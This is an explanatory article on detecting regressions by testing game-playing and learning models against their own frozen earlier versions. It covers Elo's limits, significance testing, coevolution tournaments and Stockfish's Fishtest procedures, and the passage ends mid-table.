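# Using earlier versions of a model as test opponents to detect regressions

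## How a model is tested against its own earlier versions

Developers of game-playing programs, learning agents and language models often keep earlier versions of a model and test each new version against them. The results can show whether the new version is stronger and whether it has lost any abilities the old ones had. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned by playing a second copy of itself. One player, Alpha, adjusted how it scored positions after every move. The other, Beta, kept the same scoring during each game and adopted Alpha's only after losing to it.

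Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A checkpoint is a copy of those numbers saved at one moment of training. A frozen version is a checkpoint or released model that is kept unchanged so that testers can play against it or query it again. A new version's opponent pool is the set of frozen versions it faces in training or testing. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) calls the pool a "menagerie" and uses it to describe self-play, in which a model trains against its current self or earlier copies. The paper defines any self-play scheme by two rules, one for choosing pool members for the next game and one for adding versions to the pool or removing them.

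Past versions make convenient opponents. They take almost no extra work to obtain, since most training programs save checkpoints anyway in case of a crash. A saved version with the same settings, such as search time per move, will also play at the same strength next year, whereas a human champion learns and ages. A recent version is also close to the new one in skill, which makes changes in strength easier to detect. If a chess program beats a random mover in all 100 games, and would have done so a month ago, its developers learn nothing from the match about the month's work.

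Often there is also little else to test a model against. Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, and Hernandez and colleagues point out that newly invented games have no expert players. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) observe in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that once self-play has taken agents far beyond human level, only other such agents can really test them.

### Training, promotion and measurement

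Developers use opponent pools for training, promotion decisions and measurement, and they can easily mistake a good result in one use for a good result in another.

During training, the model plays against opponents drawn from a pool of its saved checkpoints. If the opponent were always the current model, it would change with every update, making it harder to learn against. The method in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) therefore draws one fixed opponent at the start of each episode. It selects the latest checkpoint with probability p and otherwise chooses among the earlier ones with equal probability, so a smaller p gives more varied opponents.

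A promotion match decides whether a candidate replaces the reigning version. In Samuel's checkers program, Alpha was the candidate and Beta the reigning version, and at first Alpha needed only one win to replace Beta. Learning was erratic under that rule, with Alpha winning 16 of the first 28 games and losing 12. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes changing the rule to require a majority of wins, so that Beta would not adopt a worse scoring method after one lucky game. With this and several other changes, Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games in a new series, lost four and drew six. The two series are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error switched off the adoption procedure for some of the second.

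Testing a new version against earlier ones measures what it has gained and lost, whether or not anyone acts on the result. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents to play simulated badminton and ran checkpoints against 30 frozen opponents from the same run, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but an agent could do well against recent opponents and stay vulnerable to an older style.

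When developers train and test a model against the same pool of earlier versions, the model has already practised on the test. Hernandez and colleagues give an example from a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors. One agent trained only against the later half of its own history. Its checkpoints tended to beat the versions inside that window and lose to those just older than the cutoff. An agent trained against its entire history came close to beating all its predecessors. These are single training runs, though the researchers describe them as representative. The excluded versions served, in effect, as held-out opponents, meaning test opponents that played no part in training or selecting the model. An opponent is no longer held out once a developer starts choosing among candidates by how well they do against it.

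### Four versions and a hidden loss

Take a model with four versions, A, B, C and D, from oldest to newest. B beats A in 60% of games. C beats A in 70% and B in 65%. The developers then train D against B and C and leave A out. D beats C in 60% of games, B in 95% and A in 45%. A payoff matrix sets out the result of every version against every other:

| Wins of | against A | against B | against C | against D |
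|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| B | 60% | – | 35% | 5% |
| C | 70% | 65% | – | 40% |
| D | 45% | 95% | 60% | – |

Each cell and its mirror image add up to 100%. If every version were simply better than the last, all the cells below the diagonal would exceed 50%, but one does not.

D wins 45% of its games against A, the oldest opponent in the pool, whereas C won 70%. A developer who looks only at the promotion match and the average score would miss this regression and release D. D passes the promotion match by beating C, its predecessor, and it averages 70% against A and B, up from C's 67.5%. The average rises because D's 30-point gain against B outweighs its 25-point loss against A.

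A regression is the loss, in a new version of a model, of something an earlier version could do or reliably did. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that the word comes from the software industry, where it means a decline in a system's performance after an update. Programmers guard against regressions by rerunning old tests after every change.

Language models regress in the same way when they answer questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new releases within families of openly available models and counted "negative flips", questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points across five updates, but on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125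 problems its predecessor had solved. In one case, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Lucky guesses by the old model may explain some flips. On multiple-choice questions, flips clustered where the old model had been unsure, but this link was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in code.

### Why one rating per player falls short

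Developers usually condense a payoff matrix into Elo ratings, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess. Each player gets one number R, and the expected score of X against Y depends only on the difference:

E(X against Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_Y − R_X) / 400))

A draw counts as half a win. A version is expected to score 50% against an opponent with the same rating, and about 64% against one rated 100 points lower. A fitting procedure then finds the ratings whose predictions come closest to the actual results.

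No set of ratings can reproduce the results in this example. D beats C more often than not, so D needs a higher rating than C, and C needs a higher rating than A for the same reason. But A also beats D more often than not, so A would need a higher rating than D. The three versions form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, and no single ranking fits them. Under Elo's formula, the odds multiply along a chain. D's odds against C are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and C's odds against A are 70 to 30, or 2.33, so D's odds against A should be 3.5. D should therefore beat A in 78% of games, but it wins only 45%.

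Cycles occur among real programs too. Balduzzi and colleagues describe one involving two variants of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. The variant with a value network (which estimates who is winning) beat the variant with a policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy variant beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value variant in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to a larger set of programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

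A fitted rating also depends on which other versions are in the pool. With equal numbers of games in every pairing, the ratings are roughly 93 for D, 46 for C, −46 for A and −93 for B (only the differences matter). From these ratings, D is predicted to beat A in 69% of games. If B is removed and the ratings are refitted, C is rated about 12 points above D, although D beats C head to head. The choice of D over C therefore depends on whether B was kept. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a player's rating rises because the pool holds many copies of an opponent that it beats.

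Elo can rank players wrongly even when their results contain no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players. The first narrowly beats both others, and the second beats the third by a wide margin. Elo can then rate the second player above the first, because the second gains more points from its wide win than it loses from its narrow defeat.

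Elo can still be useful despite these problems. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested eight sets of real results, from tennis to votes on chatbot answers, and all eight departed significantly from the model behind the formula. In most of them, Elo still predicted the next result better than more complex systems did. They attribute this to a simple model needing less data, since most real players meet only a small fraction of the others. In their simulations, the more complex systems did better once each player had many games. A pool test is closer to the many-games case, because the tester can make every version play every other as often as the budget allows. It is therefore best to read the full matrix of results and use the rating only as a summary.

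*Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) shows that an overall rating can hide differences between a model's results on each side of a game. Tablut is a Nordic board game with unequal sides, attackers and defenders. Over 100 rounds of training, the model climbed to 1,235 points above its random starting state, a figure that is meaningful only within its own pool of opponents. In the last quarter of training, its win rate against past checkpoints rose to 86% as attacker but fell from between 70% and 80% to 52% as defender. The fall may not be a regression, because defending gets harder as stronger attackers join the pool. Determining whether it is one would require replaying the old and new versions against the same frozen attackers.

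### How many games a verdict needs

A win rate from a limited number of games is an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for language-model tests, which also apply to games that end in a win or a loss. The standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a win rate p over n games. For the difference between two independent win rates, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and chance alone produces a difference that large about one time in twenty.

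Suppose each pairing in the example consists of 100 games. The standard error is then 4.6 points for C's 70% against A and 5.0 points for D's 45%. The difference has a standard error of 6.8 points, so the 25-point drop is about 3.7 standard errors and almost certainly real. With 20 games per pairing, the standard error of the difference grows to 15 points. The same drop is then only about 1.7 standard errors, and a tester could not rule out chance.

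The evidence that D improved is much weaker than the evidence that it regressed. Its 60% score against C over 100 games is 2.0 standard errors above an even score, which is barely significant. Its 2.5-point lead in average score against A and B is only 0.6 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

Small regressions take many games to detect. A drop from 70% to 65% reaches the 1.96 threshold only with about 670 games per pairing. For a single cell near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points either way with Ding's 200 rallies and about 18 with the 30 games per cell that Hernandez and colleagues played. If a tester compares two equally good versions against 30 opponents, one or two of the comparisons will cross the threshold by chance, so the tester should play a fresh set of games for the worst-looking cell before calling it a regression. The formulas also assume that the tester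 fixed the number of games in advance. Someone who watches the running score and stops when it looks decisive needs a sequential test, which has different thresholds.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), three late checkpoints of one program each played 100 games against a fixed setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and scored 51.5%, 52% and 44%. The apparent 8-point regression at the last checkpoint is about 1.4 standard errors by the formulas above, adjusted for draws. In a separate match at a smaller search budget, the same checkpoint scored slightly higher than the other two.

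The tester can compare C and D more precisely without playing more games by having both face A from the same opening positions and comparing their results opening by opening. The luck of an easy or hard opening then largely cancels out. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever two models answer the same questions. Wang (2025) reports in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on HumanEval's 164 problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for significance without pairing and by 8 with it. If each model also answers every problem many times, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

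### Two questions about the pool

Better statistics make the cells of the matrix more exact, but they do not say whether the pool contains the right opponents.

A version that beats its ancestors may not be better in general or, in the terms used for evolved players, historical progress may not imply global progress. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes something similar, namely that a version that beats its predecessor should also beat all earlier ones. This follows if skill is transitive, meaning that whoever beats the winner also beats the loser. It can fail in a game with cycles, and a finite pool may not reveal the failure, because a version that looks beaten may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has tested. If the developers in the example had deleted A to save disk space, D would have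 a perfect record, with 60% against C and 95% against B. Even a perfect record against all three ancestors would not show how D fares against a style that none of them ever played.

Testing against many snapshots may also not amount to many different tests. Wang separates the noise in a model's answers to given questions from the noise that comes from which questions were drawn. Repeating the same questions reduces only the first kind. Likewise, 10,000 games against A measure D's performance against A very precisely, but not its performance against opponents missing from the pool. Adding checkpoints helps only to the extent that they play differently. Thirty snapshots from one training run share their starting point and most of their history, and if they also share their weaknesses, D could beat all thirty for the same reason.

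## Evolved players matched against their ancestors

In the 1990s, several research groups bred competing programs by artificial evolution. A computer scores every program in a population, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Coevolution uses two populations, such as predators and prey, and scores each program by its results against the other side. Researchers don't have to define good play, but the scores are hard to interpret because the rivals change too. If the predators catch half the prey in both generation 10 and generation 100, both sides may have improved a great deal, neither may have improved, or both may have cycled through the same strategies. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless".

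When competitors evolve together, each can improve without winning more often. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place. They can't test today's foxes against the rabbits of a million years ago, but a programmer who has saved earlier versions of evolved players can match the current ones against them.

### Three ways to match the generations

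Cliff and Miller introduced such matches in 1995, in simulations of pursuers and evaders. After a run, they took the champion (the best-scoring member) of each generation from both populations. The pursuers' champion from generation 5 then played the evaders' champions from generations 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the champions from other generations did the same. Each result became one cell in a grid, with darker shades for bigger wins. The grid is called a CIAO plot, short for "current individual versus ancestral opponent".

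With steady progress, a champion beats all older opponents, and the older the opponent, the bigger the win, so the shading changes smoothly across the plot. With regular cycling, a champion beats opponents from a few generations back, loses to somewhat older ones and beats still older ones again. The result then depends on how many generations separate the two players. That number is the same for all cells along a diagonal, so the plot should have diagonal bands.

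*Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) uses a fuller version called the master tournament. Every champion plays every opposing champion, including those that evolved later. The results form a complete payoff matrix, with predator generations along one side and prey generations along the other. In the ideal case, the champion from the later generation always wins, so predator wins fill one side of the diagonal and prey wins fill the other. A champion's total score also helps the researcher pick the best player of the run, which may not be the last.

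The dominance tournament takes much less computation. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) applied it to simulated robots that fight duels. The two champions of each generation play a match of 288 games with varying food layouts, and whichever wins more games goes forward. The first generation's winner becomes the first dominant player. Each later winner plays a 288-game match against every dominant player so far, stopping if it loses a match. It joins the list only if it beats them all, so the list cannot contain a cycle.

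| Method | Who plays whom | Matches for 100 generations | Matches for 500 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIAO plot for one population | each champion against opposing champions of its own and earlier generations | 5,050 | 125,250 |
| Master tournament | every champion against every opposing champion | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Dominance tournament, if 15 players become dominant | each generation's winner against the dominant players so far | at most 1,600 | at most 8,000 |

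A "match" in the last row means a whole series of games, 288 of them in the robot duels.

The methods also differ in what counts as better. Stanley and Miikkulainen object that a master tournament ranks a player with 499 wins out of 500 above one with 498, even if the second beats the first. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) gives an example against judging players head to head. If one player beats everybody except Z, and Z beats nobody except that player, a head-to-head comparison ranks Z higher, which is not what most people mean by strength.

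The dominance tournament detects some regressions but not all. With the four versions A, B, C and D from the earlier example, A, B and C would join the list in turn, and D would fail because it loses to A. The method would therefore catch that regression, but it would miss a loss to any version that never joined the list.

All these methods keep only one player per generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack (2004), in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, object that such monitoring measures success but ignores failure, and propose comparing whole generations instead. Their objection matters for any pool of past versions, because a developer who keeps only promoted versions has discarded the failures, some of which might have been difficult opponents.

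### Cycles that do not look like cycles

Cartlidge and Bullock checked whether a CIAO plot can reveal cycling in a game where cycling is almost guaranteed. They evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players over 256 generations. Each player consisted of three numbers, its chances of choosing rock, paper or scissors. In every generation, each player played a ten-round game against every member of the other population.

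As expected, each population kept adapting to beat the other. Around generation 120, population B's champion always played paper. Within five generations, scissors dominated among population A's champions. B then switched to rock, A to paper, B to scissors and A to rock, and by about generation 165, B's champion was back to paper. A full cycle usually took about 40 generations. The plot had the predicted diagonal bands, but they were clear only after the researchers blurred the image and traced its contours.

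In a second experiment, each player was a small machine whose next move depended on the opponent's last one. There were 25 players on each side, and the game and the number of generations were the same. The plot was a patchwork of irregular rectangles, which the researchers call tartan. The moves showed that the populations were still cycling. Whenever B's champions switched to rock, A's champions next switched to paper. But the timing varied, and two of A's eight switches to paper did not follow a switch to rock by B. Small mutations in these machines tended to have either no effect or a large one, so play stayed the same for a while and then changed abruptly.

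For the third experiment, the researchers kept the machines but removed selection, so that every player had the same chance of reproducing regardless of how well it played. The populations drifted at random, independently of each other, and the plot again showed a kind of tartan. A tartan plot is therefore consistent with both irregular cycling and no adaptation at all, and the researchers had to look at how the players played to tell these apart. They show only one run of each experiment, described as representative or typical, but one counterexample is enough to establish the ambiguity.

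This ambiguity is also common. Of 22 CIAO plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, ten were tartan, eight showed progress and four showed no progress. None had the regular bands that were supposed to indicate cycling. Some researchers had interpreted tartan plots as evidence of cycling. They may have been right, but the plots did not establish it.

The rectangles also show that a pool can contain fewer separate tests than matches. Suppose A's champions play rock for five generations and B's play rock for ten. All fifty cells in the resulting 5-by-10 block record rock against rock, so they are not fifty separate pieces of evidence.

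### Robots that forgot how to hunt

Nolfi and Floreano used a richer game, in which one small wheeled robot chased another in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. Only the predator had a camera. The prey could sense a predator only within three or four centimetres, but it could drive twice as fast. A small neural network steered each robot, and evolution set the strengths of its connections. The predator won if it touched the prey within 50 seconds, and otherwise the prey won. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations, with every member playing the champions of the ten generations before it. The researchers ran this ten times in simulation, and a repeat on physical robots gave similar results.

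Later champions were no better than earlier ones. Averaged over the ten runs, scores in the master tournament did not rise. In the best single run, they rose for a while and then dropped suddenly, and the matrix looked nothing like the ideal. Predators won about as often against newer prey as against older prey.

The cause was a cycle of four strategies:

- A predator that chases beats prey that sits still by a wall.
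- Prey that keeps moving fast beats a predator that chases.
- A predator that waits for the prey to come close beats prey that keeps moving.
- Prey that sits still beats a predator that waits.

In the best run, the prey began moving fast at generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and rediscovered fast movement at generation 58 and again at generation 98. Each change helped against the predators it faced at the time. A test against the immediately preceding rivals would have shown only success, even when the prey had lost the skill.

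### The hall of fame

In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed a remedy called the hall of fame. The researcher keeps the best player of every generation and tests new players against them for the rest of the run. A player that beats its current rivals by abandoning an older skill is then penalized, because it still faces the opponents that the skill helped to beat.

Nolfi and Floreano tried this by changing only how opponents were chosen. Each robot still met ten opponents, but the program drew them at random from all earlier generations instead of taking the ten most recent. Master tournament scores climbed throughout the run and ended close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before but kept and refined them. Even so, the best run had two phases in which the prey lost to most predators from a few generations earlier.

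The researchers then matched the best robots from the ten hall-of-fame runs against the best from the ten ordinary runs. The hall-of-fame robots tended to be stronger, but by less than their master tournament scores had suggested.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers gave the prey a wide-angle camera, and both populations now improved steadily even without a hall of fame. Adding one raised the master tournament scores further, especially for the prey. But when robots from the two kinds of run met, those from the ordinary runs tended to win, despite their weaker record against ancestors. Results varied a lot from run to run, and hall-of-fame predators were an exception, catching ordinary prey more often than they caught hall-of-fame prey. The reversal is best treated as a tendency in twenty runs of one game, but it is enough to refute the assumption that a better record against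 ancestors always means a better player.

Nolfi and Floreano suspected that competition weakens as the archive grows. In generation 20, about five of the ten randomly drawn opponents come from the last ten generations, but in generation 100 only about one does. New players therefore face less and less pressure to adapt to their current rivals. Miconi calls this an "ossification" of the test, in which each new champion adds a smaller share of novelty until the players are in effect training against a fixed set of opponents. In 2026, experiments on Core War programs made it possible to measure how much history to keep.

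Another of Nolfi and Floreano's experiments suggests that a robot with a good record can still lose to opponents evolved specifically to beat it. They froze the best robot from a run and evolved opponents against it alone, starting from random networks. In the chases described so far, the opponents reached near-perfect results within 100 generations, even against champions from the camera runs, where the master tournament had indicated real progress. These opponents were specialists, good against that champion and similar robots. In a harder arena with lights and obstacles, eight of ten attempts to evolve a predator failed, mostly because the first generations never caught the prey, which left no successful predators to select. Effective prey still evolved against the best predators in that arena.

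### Historical and global progress

The two kinds of success in the camera experiment are historical progress and global progress. Historical progress is improvement against earlier versions of the same lineage or, with two populations, against the opponents that the lineage has met. Global progress is improvement against the wider range of possible opponents. Miconi distinguishes both from local progress, which is improvement against current opponents only.

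The definitions differ only in the set of opponents. Let S(x, T) be the average score of player x against a set of opponents T. A new player x′ is an improvement on its ancestor x if

S(x′, T) > S(x, T)

The set T contains the current opponents for local progress, all opponents met so far for historical progress, and all possible opponents for global progress. The new player and its ancestor must both face the same set, so a win over the ancestor does not establish that the new player has made progress.

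Suppose there are 100 possible opponents and a lineage has met ten of them. The ancestor beats six of those ten and 60 of the other 90. Its successor beats nine of the ten but only 45 of the other 90. The historical score, measured against the ten, has risen from 60% to 90%, while the global score, measured against all 100, has fallen from 66% to 54%. Testing only against the ten familiar opponents would not reveal the fall.

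Within the familiar set, an average can still hide a loss, as it did for version D in the earlier example. Miconi discusses a stricter criterion, Pareto dominance, under which a player is better only if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. D is not better than C by this criterion. It catches every regression against opponents in the pool, but it often leaves two players unranked, since decent players usually have different weak spots. Miconi cites experiments by Ficici and Pollack in which more than 75% of all the players explored were not dominated by any other.

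### Reading a regression from a coarse matrix

A full master tournament soon requires too much computation, and a large matrix of black and white dots is hard to read. Miconi and Channon addressed both problems by sampling in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. They evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks for 500 generations per run, and the creatures competed to be closer to a cube when time ran out. Taking roughly every tenth champion from each population reduced the matrix from 500 by 500 to 50 by 50, and the number of matches from 250,000 to 2,500.

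A reader can find regressions in such a matrix by following the results of successive champions against one opponent. A regression appears where a champion loses to that opponent after the previous champion in the sample beat it. A single loss means that later champions quickly recovered the ability, while a long run of consecutive losses means that it disappeared permanently, or at least for a long time.

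In one run, the second population had a champion around generation 110 that could beat all 50 sampled opponents, including those from later generations. Ten generations later, the population had replaced it with a champion that lost to the current rival, and the losses continued until about generation 180. The champions from generations 90 to 110 would have won all those matches. Miconi and Channon explain the replacement by over-specialisation. A newcomer became champion because it got slightly closer to the cube against the rival at the time. When the rivals changed, it lost that advantage, and the population no longer had the earlier champions' broader skill.

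They also describe a regression that begins when a strong new opponent beats every member of the population. The member that loses least badly becomes champion, though it may be poor against everyone else. This could happen to any developer who promotes versions by their results against a single hard opponent.

Sampling one champion every ten generations can miss a skill that disappears and returns between samples. Miconi and Channon argue that long-term trends matter more, which is reasonable for studying a run as a whole. A developer about to release a particular version can still use every tenth ancestor as an opponent, but needs to test that version even if the sample would have skipped it.

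Many columns in their matrix were also nearly identical, meaning that champions from different generations beat and lost to almost the same opponents. Miconi and Channon infer that the population had converged on one type of creature and that later evolution only fine-tuned it. The 50 champions therefore provided far fewer than 50 different tests. Testers can check any opponent pool for this redundancy by comparing columns of results they already have.

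### Matches between separate runs

Miconi and Channon then matched creatures from two separate runs, numbered 13 and 3, each with populations A and B. Every sampled champion played the 50 opponents from its own run and the 100 champions of the other run, for a maximum of 150 wins. The two best, from around generations 340 and 360 of population 13-B, came close to 150 wins and beat every opponent from their own run. Several other champions of 13-B also beat every opponent from their own run but did much worse overall, so matches within the run had not revealed a large difference in strength.

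Population 3-A had three sampled champions that beat every opponent in their own run, while population 13-A had none. Yet from about generation 100 onward, all the champions of 3-A scored much lower in the wider test than those of 13-A, probably because 3-A had evolved against weaker rivals. Testing within either run could not have revealed this reversal, though two runs are too few to show how often such reversals happen.

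Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, later argued that much of the disappointment with coevolution came from confusing local, historical and global progress. Selection directly produces only local progress. Researchers had assumed that local progress would add up to historical progress, which the robot chase disproves. They had also assumed that historical progress would add up to global progress, which the camera experiment disproves. An archive such as the hall of fame can make the first assumption hold by including old opponents in the current test. It can't do the same for the second, because it can't include opponents that have never existed. CIAO plots, master tournaments and dominance tournaments have the same limit. Miconi likens using them to measure global progress to the machine learning mistake of testing a model on its training data.

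One reply is that a long enough history eventually covers all possible opponents. De Jong made this case for MAXSOLVE, an archive method that guarantees progress against the opponents seen so far. The method may discard a player that would have done better against unseen opponents, but De Jong argued that with enough further search, such a player will turn up again and show its advantage. Miconi accepts this argument but considers it nearly useless in practice, since it holds only once the search has covered a large part of all possible opponents.

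The criticism applies to good results more than to bad ones. If a new champion loses to an opponent that its ancestor reliably beat, it has lost some ability, even though the opponent came from the same run. That loss may still have been worth accepting. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that in some games no strategy is good against everything, so the best a population can do is switch to whatever beats its current rival. On that view, the prey's loss of fast movement at generation 36 was not a mistake. Miconi replies that players still have an average score against all possible opponents, even if nobody can compute it, and that some can be better than others by that standard without any being unbeatable.

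Researchers can estimate that hidden average by matching players from separate runs, but the number of matches needed rises with the square of the number of runs. By Miconi's formula, sampling 50 champions from each run takes about 5,000 matches for two runs and about 125,000 for ten.

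## Stockfish: each change tested against the version before it

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, write most changes by hand and test them one at a time. A new version with the proposed change, or patch, plays thousands of games against the current version. If the new version passes and the maintainers accept it, it becomes the opponent for the next patch. The evolved champions of the 1990s, by contrast, changed at random, and researchers usually played the generations against each other only after a run had ended.

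The games run on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains that each computer downloads and compiles both versions, plays a batch of games from a shared book of openings and uploads the results. A central server stops the test once the evidence is strong enough. The Stockfish project reports that volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in the year before Stockfish 15's release.

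Using the previous version as the opponent also keeps the statistics simple. Grant's *SPRT when not used for self testing* describes the problems with using rival engines instead. Two successive versions of one engine are roughly equal in strength, so a tester can look for a difference just above zero. A rival might be 130 points stronger, and the tester would have to measure that gap first and again after every accepted patch. A patch might also pass against two rivals and fail against a third.

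### When to stop a match

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which compares two hypotheses about the difference in strength between the versions. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the values Stockfish uses. When a patch is meant to make the engine stronger, the first stage tests a difference of 0 against a gain of 2 points. As results come in, the server updates the log-likelihood ratio:

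LLR = ln [ P(results, if the gain is 2) / P(results, if the gain is 0) ]

The ratio starts at zero and rises when the results fit the second hypothesis better. The patch passes at +2.94 and fails at −2.94. These bounds come from the error rates the developers accept, 5% in each direction, since ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. At the upper bound, the results are 19 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. A clearly good or bad patch reaches a bound quickly, while one near the midpoint between the hypotheses can take hundreds of thousands of games.

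A patch's true effect rarely equals either hypothesis. For any other effect, the chance of passing is approximately

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.94x))

Here x is how far the true effect lies above the midpoint between the two hypotheses, divided by half the distance between them. A patch whose true effect is at the midpoint passes half the time. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that a 1% speed-up, worth 1.43 points in long games, has a nearly 85% chance of passing a test of 0.25 against 1.75. The formula gives 84% for the same case.

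Most patches have to pass two stages of testing. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* sets the first stage at 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the second at 60 seconds plus 0.6. The second stage of a gain test is also stricter, with hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5. A patch with no effect passes the first stage 5% of the time and the second stage about 1.2% of the time.

Patches that remove or simplify code go through a non-regression test, with hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25 at both stages. The developers want simpler code even if it adds no strength, so the patch only has to avoid a noticeable loss. A simplification with no effect passes each stage about 90% of the time. The project restricts the use of non-regression tests because patches that add useless code would pass them just as easily.

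### Pairs of games and normalised Elo

Fishtest scores games in pairs, with each version playing the same opening once as White and once as Black. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* reports that openings giving one side an advantage work better for testing than balanced ones. *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (Pohl, 2026) gives the results of a tournament that Pohl, an independent tester, ran from such openings. White won 59,626 of the 120,000 games and Black won 1,001. If each version wins as White, the pair is level and the opening's effect cancels out.

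A pair of games can yield 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the server uses the frequencies of these five outcomes, which saves many games compared with counting wins, draws and losses. It estimates those frequencies from the match itself, which makes the test a "generalised" SPRT.

The hypotheses are in normalised Elo, which divides the advantage by the spread of the results:

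normalised Elo = 347 × (s − 0.5) / σ

Here s is the new version's average score per game and σ is the standard deviation per game, estimated from the pairs. An opening book that produces more draws shrinks both the new version's advantage and the standard deviation. A change of book would alter how long a test takes with ordinary Elo, but with normalised Elo the expected length for a given true difference depends only on the two hypotheses.

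### A simplification that passed

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250402-1537* (2025) records the tests of an April 2025 patch that simplified part of the engine's search. The short non-regression test ended after 86,304 games, with 22,251 wins, 22,084 losses and 41,969 draws. The new version scored 50.097%, a lead of 0.67 Elo points. The margin of error, calculated from the pair results, was about 1.2 points either way. Treating the games as independent would have widened it to 1.7, and getting back to 1.2 would have taken about twice as many games.

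In normalised Elo, the lead is 1.31. For differences this small, the log-likelihood ratio is close to the number of games, times the distance between the hypotheses, times the lead over their midpoint, divided by 347²:

86,304 × 2.00 × (1.31 + 0.75) / 347² = 2.95

This matches the value Fishtest reported. The patch passed because its lead was well above the midpoint of −0.75. The results fit any true difference between roughly −0.5 and +1.9 ordinary points, so they don't show an improvement, and the simplified version could be slightly weaker than the old one. They do make a loss of 1.75 normalised points (about 0.9 ordinary points) unlikely.

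The long test took 199,158 games, with 50,655 wins and 50,617 losses, a lead of 38 games or 0.07 points. A patch can pass with more losses than wins. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20201231-1648* (2020) records the short test of another simplification, in which the new version won 18,111 games and lost 18,278, a deficit of 0.3 points. It passed because the hypotheses were then −1.25 and 0.25, and the result was closer to 0.25.

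### The reverts of January 2020

In January 2020, five recent patches appeared to have made the engine weaker, according to the maintainers' account reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020). The patches adjusted details such as the penalty for a trapped rook and how the search learns from captures it has skipped. Each had passed testing and been merged, but a regression test, a longer match against an earlier version, then showed a net loss.

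The maintainers tested removing each of the five patches as if it were a simplification, in both short and long games, with hypotheses of −1.5 and 0.5. All ten tests passed, each after 16,920 to 97,332 games, and the version without the patch won more games than it lost in every test. A test of removing all five together passed after only 7,829 long games, with 1,079 wins and 964 losses. The maintainers reverted all five on 31 January. A new regression test gave a neutral result, and they announced stricter hypotheses for future tests.

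The removal tests do not prove that each patch was harmful, because removing a useless patch would also pass about 81% of the time. The joint test of removing all five is stronger evidence, with an estimated gain of 5.1 Elo points, plus or minus about 4, though a test that stops early on a pass tends to overstate the gain.

Deberger (2020), in *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches*, asked whether the episode undermined the long-held assumption that small, independent improvements add up. The retests give no sign that it did. In long games, the estimated gains from removing each of the five patches separately add up to 5.3 points, almost the same as the estimated gain from removing them together, although the error margins are too wide to rule out some interaction.

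In the same discussion, a member called lucasart blamed "p-hacking", or trying variations until one passes by luck, and complained that the short test filtered out almost nothing. Both stages had once tested 0 against 5, but Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200115-1040* (2020) lists a mid-January patch for which the short stage tested −1 against 3 and the long stage tested 0 against 2.

Over the next few days, Deberger reported a sixth and a seventh revert. Both undid changes that were already in Stockfish 11, then the latest release. A match against that release could not have exposed these faults, because both sides would have had them.

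### Thirteen thousand candidates and one opponent

Lucasart's complaint about the short test can be checked with the formula for passing. For Stockfish 15, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept about 200. Suppose that all 13,000 had no effect on strength, and that each got one attempt at a gain test. The expected number of false passes depends heavily on the hypotheses:

| Hypotheses, short stage / long stage | Pass short stage | Pass long stage | Pass both | False passes among 13,000 |
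|---|---|---|---|---|
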